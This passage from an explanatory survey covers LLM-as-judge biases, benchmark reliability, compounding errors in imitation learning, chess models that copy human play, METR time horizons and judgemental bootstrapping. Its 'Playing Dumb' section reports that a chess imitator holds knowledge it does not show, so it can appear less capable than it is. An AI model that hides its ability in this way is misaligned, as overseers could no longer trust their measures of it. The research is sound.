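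Model judges may also favour their own writing. Rao and Callison-Burch cite Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found this bias. One possible reason is that models give better grades to text they can easily predict, which includes their own.

A model's preference for its own text is easy to confuse with the effect of answer order. In Yagubyan's experiment, on 21 of 29 questions (72%), GPT-4o-mini usually chose the answer labelled "first". GPT-4o-mini had also written that answer, so the figure could reflect a preference for the first position, for its own text or for both.

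The third bias concerns length. Earlier studies found that model judges favour longer answers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, instead measured how far judges use length as a sign of padding. Three model judges rated 2,500 answers from 25 models for verbosity, meaning unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, and people rated 300 of the same answers. When Contreras averaged the ratings for each model, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with the number of words at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people. Length usually goes with padding and is easy to detect, so a judge can rely on it instead of looking for padding.

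However, the gap between 0.87 and 0.44 probably exaggerates the difference between judges and people. The human averages had a reliability of only 0.31, where 1 means no noise, so even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of about 0.56. Correcting for the noise raises the human figure from 0.44 to about 0.79.

### Grades that run low

Rao and Callison-Burch divided the work that raters had graded on a scale into seven sets. On six of them, all three language models gave lower grades on average than people. The difference was largest for the learners' essays, where 36.3% of people's grades were at level 4 or 5, the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of any model's grades. A constant offset like this does little harm if a developer only wants to rank the essays, but it matters a great deal if there is a pass mark.

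Part of an offset can come from how researchers process the human grades. Nearly half of the essay grades were averages that fell exactly between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up. Compared with the rounded grades, one version of the Decider graded the essays 0.46 of a level too low. If the researchers had rounded down, its offset would have been almost zero.

One explanation for the low grades is that people follow conventions missing from the rubric. The essay rubric labels its top grammar grade "native-like". A literal reader might refuse that grade to any essay with a mistake, while an experienced teacher would forgive a few slips. Rao and Callison-Burch cite Mathew and colleagues (2026), who found that language models penalise essays for minor errors that human graders discount.

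Rao and Callison-Burch reached this explanation after looking at the errors and have not tested it by rewriting the rubric. The explanation also doesn't fit the Decider. Another version of that model read the same descriptions and matched the human essay grades 51.0% of the time, almost exactly the human level.

A judge that rarely gives top grades also spreads its grades less than people do, so a good essay and an excellent one may get the same grade. The essay results can't show how much the range truly narrows, because lowering every grade by the same amount would also make top grades rare. Yagubyan's judges had a similar problem at the top of the scale, giving the two sets of answers averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Small differences were to be expected because Yagubyan had chosen answers of similar quality, but any single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so a difference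 between an 8 and a 9 would mean little.

### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

Yagubyan asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the same two answers 50 times for each of the 29 questions. On average, 86% of a model's verdicts on a question matched its most common verdict on that question. Two runs disagree with each other more often than one run disagrees with the majority. For example, if 20% of runs go against the majority, two runs will differ 32% of the time.

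Most of the instability came from 15 of the 29 questions, where an average of 23.6% of runs went against the majority, compared with 2.9% on the other 14. The two judges' usual verdicts agreed on 22 questions (76%), with a kappa of 0.51. Rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the usual verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The study is small and covers only one developer's models, but it shows that a close ranking can depend on the choice of judge and prompt.

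Setting the temperature to zero cut the share of runs that differed from the model's usual verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. At the normal temperature, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. These measures make a judge more repeatable, but its usual verdict can still be wrong. The Decider gave identical verdicts when Rao and Callison-Burch ran it twice on the same work, yet its main version matched the human grade between 41% and 70% of the time, depending on the set.

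Consistency is still some guide to accuracy when comparing different judges. Feng and colleagues compared thirteen models and found that the more consistent judges tended to do better on two tests with answer keys, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89.

### Errors that judges share

A panel of different models can be more accurate than a single model, depending on how much their errors overlap. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all err on the same cases, the vote is right only 80% of the time. The previous section reports measurements of this overlap, called error consistency, for images.

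Rao and Callison-Burch found that the three language models shared most of Jev's most confident errors, even though Jev works differently from an ordinary language model. They took the 12 errors about which Jev had been most confident from each of the seven sets of graded work, 84 in total. Of the language models' 252 verdicts on these cases, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong grade.

Some errors would be repeated just because all the judges are strict. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to other work that people had graded the same. Those rates alone would have produced 50.3% repetition. For the Decider's most confident errors, the actual repetition rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

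Some of these "errors" may be defensible answers. In the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. But on all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human grades. This resembles the CIFAR-10 result, where classifiers made the same mistakes as one another but often different ones from people.

No panel was significantly more accurate than its most accurate member. In a simulated scheme, a decision model kept the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. This often cut costs by more than half, but with the low-cost language models it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. The scheme can improve on the language model only in cases where the decision model is right and the language model is wrong, and there were few such cases with Jev.

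Feng and colleagues did find that panels could improve consistency by up to 15%. The two results are compatible because voting can remove each judge's random variation while leaving the errors that all the judges share.

Nobody has established why the errors are so similar. The models may have learned from similar text, or they may all read rubrics too literally. Using better models may not make the errors less similar. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Rao and Callison-Burch cite, compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

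Shared errors can also make a bad measurement look sound. Contreras gave the 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour, and each gave very stable answers. Their self-descriptions of how responsive they were to the user correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings of their behaviour, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would think it worked fairly well. The difference between the two correlations was barely statistically significant, so the finding is tentative.

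### Correcting a measured pass rate

When a judge only marks answers as right or wrong, its errors bias the overall pass rate in a predictable way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that passes 90% of right answers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and fails 70% of wrong ones (a specificity of 0.7).

Suppose that this judge marks 1,000 answers, of which 500 are right. It passes 450 of the right answers and 150 of the wrong ones, so the measured pass rate is 60% when the true rate is 50%. The size and direction of the bias depend on the true rate:

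| True pass rate | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Measured pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 180 | 240 | 42% |
| 50% | 450 | 150 | 60% |
| 75% | 675 | 75 | 75% |
| 90% | 810 | 30 | 84% |

The judge's two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is 75%. It overrates models below that rate and underrates models above it. It also understates progress, so a model that improves from 50% to 90% appears to gain only 24 points instead of 40.

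The correction reverses this arithmetic:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. If the measured pass rate were 30%, the corrected rate would be zero, because this judge would pass 30% of answers even if all of them were wrong.

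To use the formula, a developer needs to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which requires paying people to label a sample of answers. The size of that sample limits the precision of the result, however many answers the judge marks. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for this judge and a measured rate of 30%, a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 labelled answers.

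The correction also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones. A preference for familiar writing would break this assumption. If the judge passes 40% of a related model's wrong answers instead of 30%, and that model is right half the time, the measured rate is 65% and the corrected rate is still too high at 58%. Labelling a separate sample for each model would avoid the problem but would require more human labels. The formula also treats the human labels as the truth, which is a greater problem for judgements that people find hard.

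### Judgements that take people hours

Some questions, such as whether a politician's claim is true, take a person hours of research to answer. The research organisation Ought called the answers slow judgements. In *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought worked with Owain Evans and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to try to train machines to predict them. The main obstacle was the time needed to collect examples, because a single label could take five hours.

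The team's solution was to collect many quick judgements and a smaller number of slow ones. A learning algorithm would learn to predict the slow judgements, treating the quick ones as noisy labels. The tasks were rough numerical estimation, political fact-checking and evaluating machine learning papers. Ought also wanted the system to recognise when it was unlikely to be right, so it could ask a person for help.

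The project's 2018 report, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, did not settle whether the method works. The team collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people and tried several standard algorithms, but concluded that the data had serious limitations and that a good test would need more work.

Today's language models can attempt such questions without training on thousands of slow judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between two proposals for AI safety research. This task has no known right answer, so the benchmark uses the preferences of experienced researchers.

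Ten researchers graded proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades. Before discussion, researchers from different pairs agreed only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The benchmark therefore keeps 92 comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and graded the two proposals at least two points apart. The researchers estimated that other experts would choose the same proposal 77% of the time in these comparisons.

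The models scored between about 41% and 60%. Fable 5 did best, rising from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. The human figure is uncertain too. In 50 of the comparisons, another researcher had graded both proposals, and agreement was 83%.

Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the models' poor results. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the probability a model assigned to its choice by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions in the rubric not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 comparisons where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 comparisons between answers to different questions. Some of its errors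 may therefore come from focusing too much on the question, which could be easier to fix than poor research judgement.

Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. On 92 comparisons, guessing would usually produce a score between 40% and 60%, so even the lowest score doesn't mean that a model systematically picks the worse proposals.

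### When the human answers are uncertain

Feng and colleagues argue that human ratings are a poor gold standard. When they gave people the test with swapped answers, people were inconsistent on up to 33% of pairs in complex tasks. The best models were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Asking more people can reduce random errors, as a later section explains, but not errors that come from a shared mistaken belief.

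Uncertain labels can make a good machine look worse than it is, as with the eye photographs earlier. If the researchers in TASTE were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, a machine that was always right would score only about 87%.

Unclear cases can also make a weak machine look close to human level. Suppose half the cases are clear, and on these people agree with each other 95% of the time and with the machine 85% of the time. On the other half, everyone is guessing and all the agreement rates are 50%. Overall, people agree with each other 72.5% of the time and with the machine 67.5% of the time, so the unclear cases have halved the gap from 10 points to 5. TASTE reduces this problem by leaving out comparisons the researchers were unsure about.

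The remaining labels may still not reflect careful thought. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which is much closer to Ought's quick judgements than to its slow ones.

Another approach is to score research decisions by their results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how well they designed a series of experiments and learned from the outcomes. A separate model wrote the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better overall than a baseline made up of the best human expert on each problem, and used experimental computing about 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

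This doesn't contradict the TASTE results, because TasteVal supplies the problem, while TASTE tests whether models can pick the proposal worth pursuing. Models may be better at carrying out a line of research than at choosing one. The opinions used in TASTE may also be too uncertain to show how good the models' choices are. To find out, researchers would need to carry out some of the competing proposals and compare the results.

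## How small errors add up over a sequence of decisions

The comparisons so far have mostly been of single answers. But driving across a town, playing a game of chess or writing a program takes a long series of decisions, and a system that nearly matches people on each one can do far worse than people on the whole task.

If a system gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. A system with a 1% error rate per step therefore completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To do so 99% of the time, it would have to get about 99.99% of individual steps right.

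| Accuracy per step | No error in 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A test of 100 single decisions could hardly distinguish a person who is right 99.9% of the time from a machine that is right 99% of the time. But the person would complete a 100-step task without an error about 90% of the time, and the machine about 37%. Safe driving involves many more steps, and a later section describes the error rates it requires.

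### When errors are not independent

People and machines often notice and correct their errors, but the calculation assumes they never do. A system that errs on 1% of steps and corrects nine in ten of its errors leaves only 0.1% of steps wrong. Its chance of finishing 100 steps with no uncorrected errors is 90%, up from 37% if it corrected none. Making a tenth as many errors would give the same improvement.

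*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how AI agents correct their errors in software engineering (SWE). An agent writes automatic tests, then keeps changing its program until it passes them. A bad decision usually delays the project but doesn't ruin it. The method works less well when tests are expensive to run, or when the agent can't easily tell good work from bad.

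Errors can also cluster. At a 1% error rate, 100 runs of 100 steps contain about 100 errors. If the errors fall at random, about 63 of the runs have at least one. If they all fall in ten unusually hard runs, the other 90 have no errors.

Bunched errors are harmful when one causes the next. A mistake can put a system in a situation it handles badly, where it makes more mistakes. Systems that learn by copying people's actions are particularly prone to this.

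### Behavioural cloning

In behavioural cloning, a machine learns to act by copying recorded human actions, one step at a time. To build a steering program, for example, an engineer records what a driver sees and how the driver steers, then trains a network to predict the steering from the image. The training is the same as for a network that labels photographs.

When the network is in use, its steering determines what the camera sees next, whereas its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph follows. If it turns slightly too far left, the next image shows the edge of the road a little closer. The driver rarely went that close to the edge, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back.

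Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Take a task of T steps, in which each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (a complete failure). Suppose that in the situations the person gets into, the copy chooses a wrong action with average probability ε. The copy's expected total cost can then exceed the person's by as much as T²ε. The reasoning goes like this:

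1. Until the copy makes its first mistake, it is in the same situations as the person, where its error rate is ε. The chance that it slips at some point in T steps is therefore at most Tε.
2. After a slip, it may be somewhere the recordings don't cover, and a low ε guarantees nothing there. In the worst case it fails at every remaining step, which costs at most T.
3. Multiplying the chance of a slip by the cost of a slip gives Tε × T, or T²ε.

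For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 10. If each error affected only one step, the expected loss would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the task would double that loss to 0.2 but quadruple the limit to 40.

Some tasks do show this growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. With a 1% error rate and the correct previous item to work from, the program would make one mistake in 100 predictions. If it has to work from its own previous answer instead, a wrong answer can carry forward until another error reverses it, and the formula for this case gives about 29 mistakes in 100.

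### Asking the person what to do in the copy's own situations

More recordings of good driving may not solve the problem, since they mostly show the same situations again. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects examples from the places where the copy actually ends up:

1. Record the person doing the task and train a copy on the recordings.
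2. Let the copy do the task and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the person what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples and train a new copy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the copy that performs best in a separate test.

The guarantee for DAgger depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. If the copy handles the first part of a task and the person finishes it, giving the copy one more step adds at most u, and only if the copy chooses wrongly on that step. Over T steps, the extra cost is therefore at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the copy itself reaches. The full theorem adds a constant to this bound and requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT.

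If a person could recover from any slip at a cost of 3, the limit for 100 steps and a 0.1% error rate would be 0.3 plus the constant, compared with 10 for behavioural cloning. But even a person can't recover once the car has gone over a cliff. In such tasks the recovery cost u can be as large as T, so the limit again grows with the square of T.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A program that learned to steer only from a person's demonstration laps kept falling off, and extra laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike. A program trained with DAgger, which added about one lap of new data per round, almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

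In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Its copy often got stuck against obstacles, a position the expert had never been in, but copies trained with DAgger learned to get free. DAgger helped less with reading handwritten words letter by letter, where it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, the program's previous answer was only a small part of what it used to identify the next letter.

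*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later gave behavioural cloning a better guarantee, proving that the copy's total shortfall against the expert can be kept proportional to T without asking the expert anything further. The result applies when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the copy uses one rule at every step, and the type of network can represent the expert's behaviour. The training must also penalise the copy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action.

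This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result, because they took the error rate per step as given, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of recordings. A recording of a longer task gives the copy more steps to learn from. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall as a share of total reward did not grow with the length of the task.

However, people don't always act the same way in the same situation. Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary like this, quadratic growth in error can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. They also accept that methods like DAgger probably help in practice, for reasons the theory doesn't yet capture well.

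### Maia, a chess program that copies human mistakes

Maia is a chess program designed to predict the move that a player of a given rating would make, including the mistakes that most engineers would want a system trained on human decisions to leave out. Chess suits this aim because websites have recorded huge numbers of games, ratings measure each player's skill, and chess engines can evaluate every move.

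For *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) adapted the network design of AlphaZero, a program that had reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, but trained it on games between people on the chess website Lichess. They trained nine versions on 12 million games each, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the site was 1525.

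Maia takes the current position and each player's last six moves as input, and predicts the move it rates most likely. It doesn't search through continuations, as strong engines do, because searching made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. The researchers tested it on moves from other games, leaving out openings and moves made in a rush. They also tested Stockfish, a leading engine, with limits on how far ahead it could search, and Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

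| Program | Human moves predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Stockfish, with limited search | 33–41% |
| Leela, at various stages of training | up to 46% |
| Maia, ratings 1100 to 1900 | 46–53% |

Each version of Maia was most accurate at predicting the moves of players near its own rating band. The weakened versions of Stockfish all predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, even though chess sites use such versions as fair opponents for weaker players. An engine can lose as often as a beginner but make different mistakes, just as an image classifier can be as accurate as people but misclassify different pictures.

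Maia was less accurate when the person's move was bad, but it still predicted bad moves better than Leela did in almost every comparison. A score near 100% is unlikely, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

### Maia's successors

The nine separate versions of Maia were inconsistent in how they predicted people improve. They might predict that players at one level would find the right move, players at the next would blunder, and players one level higher would find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings into account. The predicted chance of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of a sample of positions, up from 1% with the original versions.

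Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions from fast games:

| Program | Human moves predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Maia, using the version nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie (2024) | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Part of the improvement came from information about earlier positions in the game. Maia-2 used only the current position, which in theory is nearly all that a perfect player needs, but people follow plans and have habits. Monroe and colleagues found that adding the seven previous positions made predictions substantially more accurate, while going back 31 positions brought no significant further gain. *Otter* (2026), which uses the players' clocks as well as earlier moves, reports 55.2% accuracy on a different set of games, compared with 47.6% for a version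 given only the position.

Other successors change whom the program imitates or how users control it. *Matilda* (2026) reports that early attempts to copy a particular player needed at least 5,000 of that player's games, while a later method that starts from players with a similar style needs only about 20. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) lets users describe the opening and playing strength they want in ordinary language.

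A chess program can predict individual human moves well and still play whole games at the wrong strength. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues built Allie, which predicts a person's moves, how long they would think, and when they would resign. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), they describe a version that searches ahead for longer when it predicts that a person would think for longer. The search barely affected Allie's accuracy in predicting human moves, which Monroe and colleagues put at 55.9% with the search and 55.7% without.

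The effect on whole games was much larger. In a study of 7,483 online games against 2,412 people, the version with this search was on average within 49 rating points of its opponents' strength, far closer than the versions without search. One blunder can lose a game of chess, so the search could greatly affect results even though it presumably changed only a few moves.

### What the copy knows when it blunders

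A beginner may lose a queen because they don't see the threat. When Maia-2 imitates that beginner, its internal calculations may still represent the threat. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one.

The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from Maia-2's internal numbers. These classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and the rating setting made almost no difference to their accuracy. The researchers then retrained only the network's final layer, which turns those numbers into a move. On new positions, the retrained Maia-2 chose the best move 82.8% of the time at the lowest ratings, up from 14.4%.

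Most of the information needed for better moves was therefore present at the low setting. The researchers chose positions that Maia-2 could solve at a higher setting, so the result doesn't extend to mistakes beyond the network's ability. But it does mean a system trained to imitate weak players can look less capable than it is.

### How long a task AI agents can finish

Today's AI agents use computers to carry out tasks that may take hundreds of actions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises their reliability as a time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

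*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online essay on METR's data, explains the method. METR asks engineers to attempt a set of software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log₂ t))

Here t is the task's length in minutes, α sets the overall level of the curve, and β, which is negative, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon.

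GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 4 hours 49 minutes. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones have since overtaken them. Over the period the essay covers, the 50% horizon of leading models doubled about every 6.8 months.

These curves don't match what independent errors at a constant rate would produce. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its 50% horizon would be about 3 times its 80% horizon, but a commenter on the essay put the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 at 10.6. The engineers' results don't match either. They succeeded half the time on tasks of about 98 minutes, so a constant error rate would give them a 0.1% chance of success on a 16-hour task, but their fitted curve gives 22%.

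Repairing mistakes may explain part of the difference. Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty, so an agent can fail a hard short task and complete an easy long one. Some of the fall in success on longer tasks may occur because they are harder in ways unrelated to accumulated errors.

### Comparing agents with people at each length

According to the essay, the 50% and 80% thresholds have no basis in how reliable people are, though people sometimes treat a long enough horizon at either one as a sign of human-level ability. If the curve for METR's own engineers continued, they would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks. Requiring an agent to complete half of such tasks to count as human-level would set a much higher standard than those engineers could meet.

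The essay proposes finding the length at which an agent's curve crosses the human one. For GPT-5, this was about 4.5 hours. The approximate success rates below follow from the horizons and the crossing point:

| Task length for a skilled person | METR's engineers | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 66% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% |

GPT-5 was more reliable than the engineers on short tasks, but its success rate fell faster as tasks got longer. Its 50% horizon was already longer than theirs. A comparison with a distant target would not have shown this. Measured relative to humans, the horizon of leading models doubled every 1.9 months.

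The measure becomes unstable when the two curves are almost parallel. β is −0.38 for the human curve and −0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5's, so the curves cross at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The essay warns against taking this number seriously. The number means only that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the recorded human results across the whole range of tasks tested.

METR believes the engineers had too little incentive to finish long tasks, so those human results are probably too low. If better-motivated engineers completed 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the human-relative horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would fall to 36 minutes. Comparing AI systems with people is better than using a fixed threshold, but METR's data don't yet allow a reliable comparison.

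Horizons also depend on the type of task. A Redwood Research essay from March 2026 estimated that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years, about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The essay forecast that the 90% horizon on such tasks would be only hours or days at the end of 2026, even with a 50% horizon of years or decades.

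## How a copy can become better than the people it copies

Although errors can pile up when a system copies what people do, copying how they judge can also remove errors. The CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier were right more often than the workers whose labels they had learned from. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that people are commonly confused about how a program trained only to mimic an expert could outperform that expert. Psychologists were already studying this puzzle in the 1960s, using copies simple enough to write as a single formula.

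### A formula in place of the expert

Judgemental bootstrapping means replacing an expert with a simple statistical model of that expert's own past judgements. (It is unrelated to the resampling method that statisticians call bootstrapping.) Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested it on scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. The scores came from 861 psychiatric patients, each clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed they had to read the scores as a pattern, and that merely adding them up would work badly.

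Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used each patient's MMPI scores to rate the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then used linear regression to find the formula, a weighted sum of 11 MMPI scores, that most closely matched that psychologist's ratings. He used the true diagnoses only afterwards, to check the ratings and the formulas.

| | Correlation with the diagnosis |
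| --- | --- |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula copied from a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Formula copied from that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate copied formula | 0.43 |
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they came from. When Goldberg built the formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

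Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians get bored, tired, ill and distracted, so they don't always give the same rating to the same scores. The formula keeps the psychologist's general way of weighing the evidence but rates the same scores the same way every time. The result for the average rating fits this explanation. Averaging 29 people's ratings had already removed most of the random variation, and copying that average into a formula brought no further gain.

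### The lens model equation

A formula also discards anything useful the expert does that a weighted sum can't capture. Whether the copy outperforms the expert depends on which loss is larger, and an equation from 1964 gives an exact comparison. The equation is part of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which a person uses observable cues to judge something they can't observe directly.

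r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

To use it, a researcher fits two weighted sums to the same cues, one that predicts the truth and one that predicts the judge. Every term is a correlation:

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth (the e stands for environment).
- Rₛ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge. Researchers usually read it as the judge's consistency.
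- G is how closely the predictions of the two weighted sums match. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, in the truth and in the judgements.

The formula that replaces the judge is perfectly consistent, so Rₛ becomes 1. The second term of the equation is then zero, and the formula's accuracy is G·Rₑ.

If a judge has G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.7 and Rₛ = 0.8, and C is 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50, while the formula's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The second half of the equation, where C is multiplied by √0.51 × √0.36, or about 0.43, would have to add 0.126 to close the gap. The judge is therefore more accurate than the formula only if C is above about 0.29.

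C stands for valid knowledge that the formula misses. A doctor may notice something about a patient that the researcher never recorded as a cue, or may know that a high score on one scale matters only when another score is low. If the judge departs from the formula only through carelessness, C is 0.

The psychologists in the 1970 study had some knowledge of this kind, but not enough to match their own formulas. Their C averaged 0.08, and given the averages for the other terms, they would have needed about 0.13.

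### How often the formula wins

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) gathered almost 320,000 judgements on 259 tasks from 78 papers. (The published version, from 2008, counts 249 tasks from 86 papers.) Accuracy, measured as correlation with the outcome, averaged 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the formulas copied from them. On average, the copied formulas correlated 0.81 with the formulas fitted to the outcomes (G). The fitted formulas correlated 0.79 with the outcomes (Rₑ), and the copied formulas correlated 0.80 with the judgements they were copied from (Rₛ). The errors left by the two kinds of formula correlated only 0.05 with each other (C).

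The formulas had a larger advantage where the truth was more predictable and the judges were less consistent or less experienced. Their advantage was smaller where judges had to work out the cues for themselves. C averaged 0.13 in those tasks, compared with 0.03 where the experimenter supplied the cues, probably because the judges were using information the researchers had left out.

These averages somewhat overstate the formulas' advantage over the judges. Many laboratory papers gave no value for C, so Karelaia and Hogarth set it to 0. That is reasonable given how such experiments generate their data, but it means the judge cannot outperform the formula. They also acknowledge that they calculated the formulas' accuracy from the equation, while a proper test would use new cases.

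*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered only realistic tasks and excluded studies in which judges could learn from feedback. In about four-fifths of the 52 tasks, the formulas were at least as accurate as the people they copied. Their average advantage in correlation was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. Correcting for measurement error and similar flaws, in the studies that allowed it, raised the overall advantage from 0.07 to 0.23. The uncorrected results suggest that a formula copied from an expert is about as good as the expert and much cheaper to use, and that clear gains come mostly from copying less skilled people.

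The formulas may do well mainly because adding up a few relevant cues is a good way to predict many outcomes, whoever chose the weights. Removing noise may matter less. Dawes reports in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that weighted sums beat clinical intuition even when the weights aren't well chosen, for example when every cue gets the same weight.

### Five mechanisms

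Neural networks can copy much richer judgements than a formula with 11 weights can. Cunningham starts from a case in which copying brings no gain. If a single person gives perfectly consistent answers and records everything they have observed, and the machine makes the same assumptions about the world, the machine ends up with exactly that person's beliefs. If the person records only some of their observations, the machine will generally do worse than the person. Each of the five mechanisms that let a copy do better changes something in this starting case.

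Bootstrapping relies on noise in human judgement. People's errors must differ, between people or from day to day, so that they partly cancel. The evidence for this mechanism is strong, and it helps explain the CIFAR-10 result. Suppose workers label photographs of cats correctly 82% of the time and otherwise pick one of the nine other categories at random. A network trained on their labels will learn to assign about 82% probability to "cat" and 2% to each of the others. If it always answers with the most probable category, it will be right every time. The real classifiers reached at most 90% accuracy, presumably in part because people's errors cluster on confusing pictures instead of falling at random.

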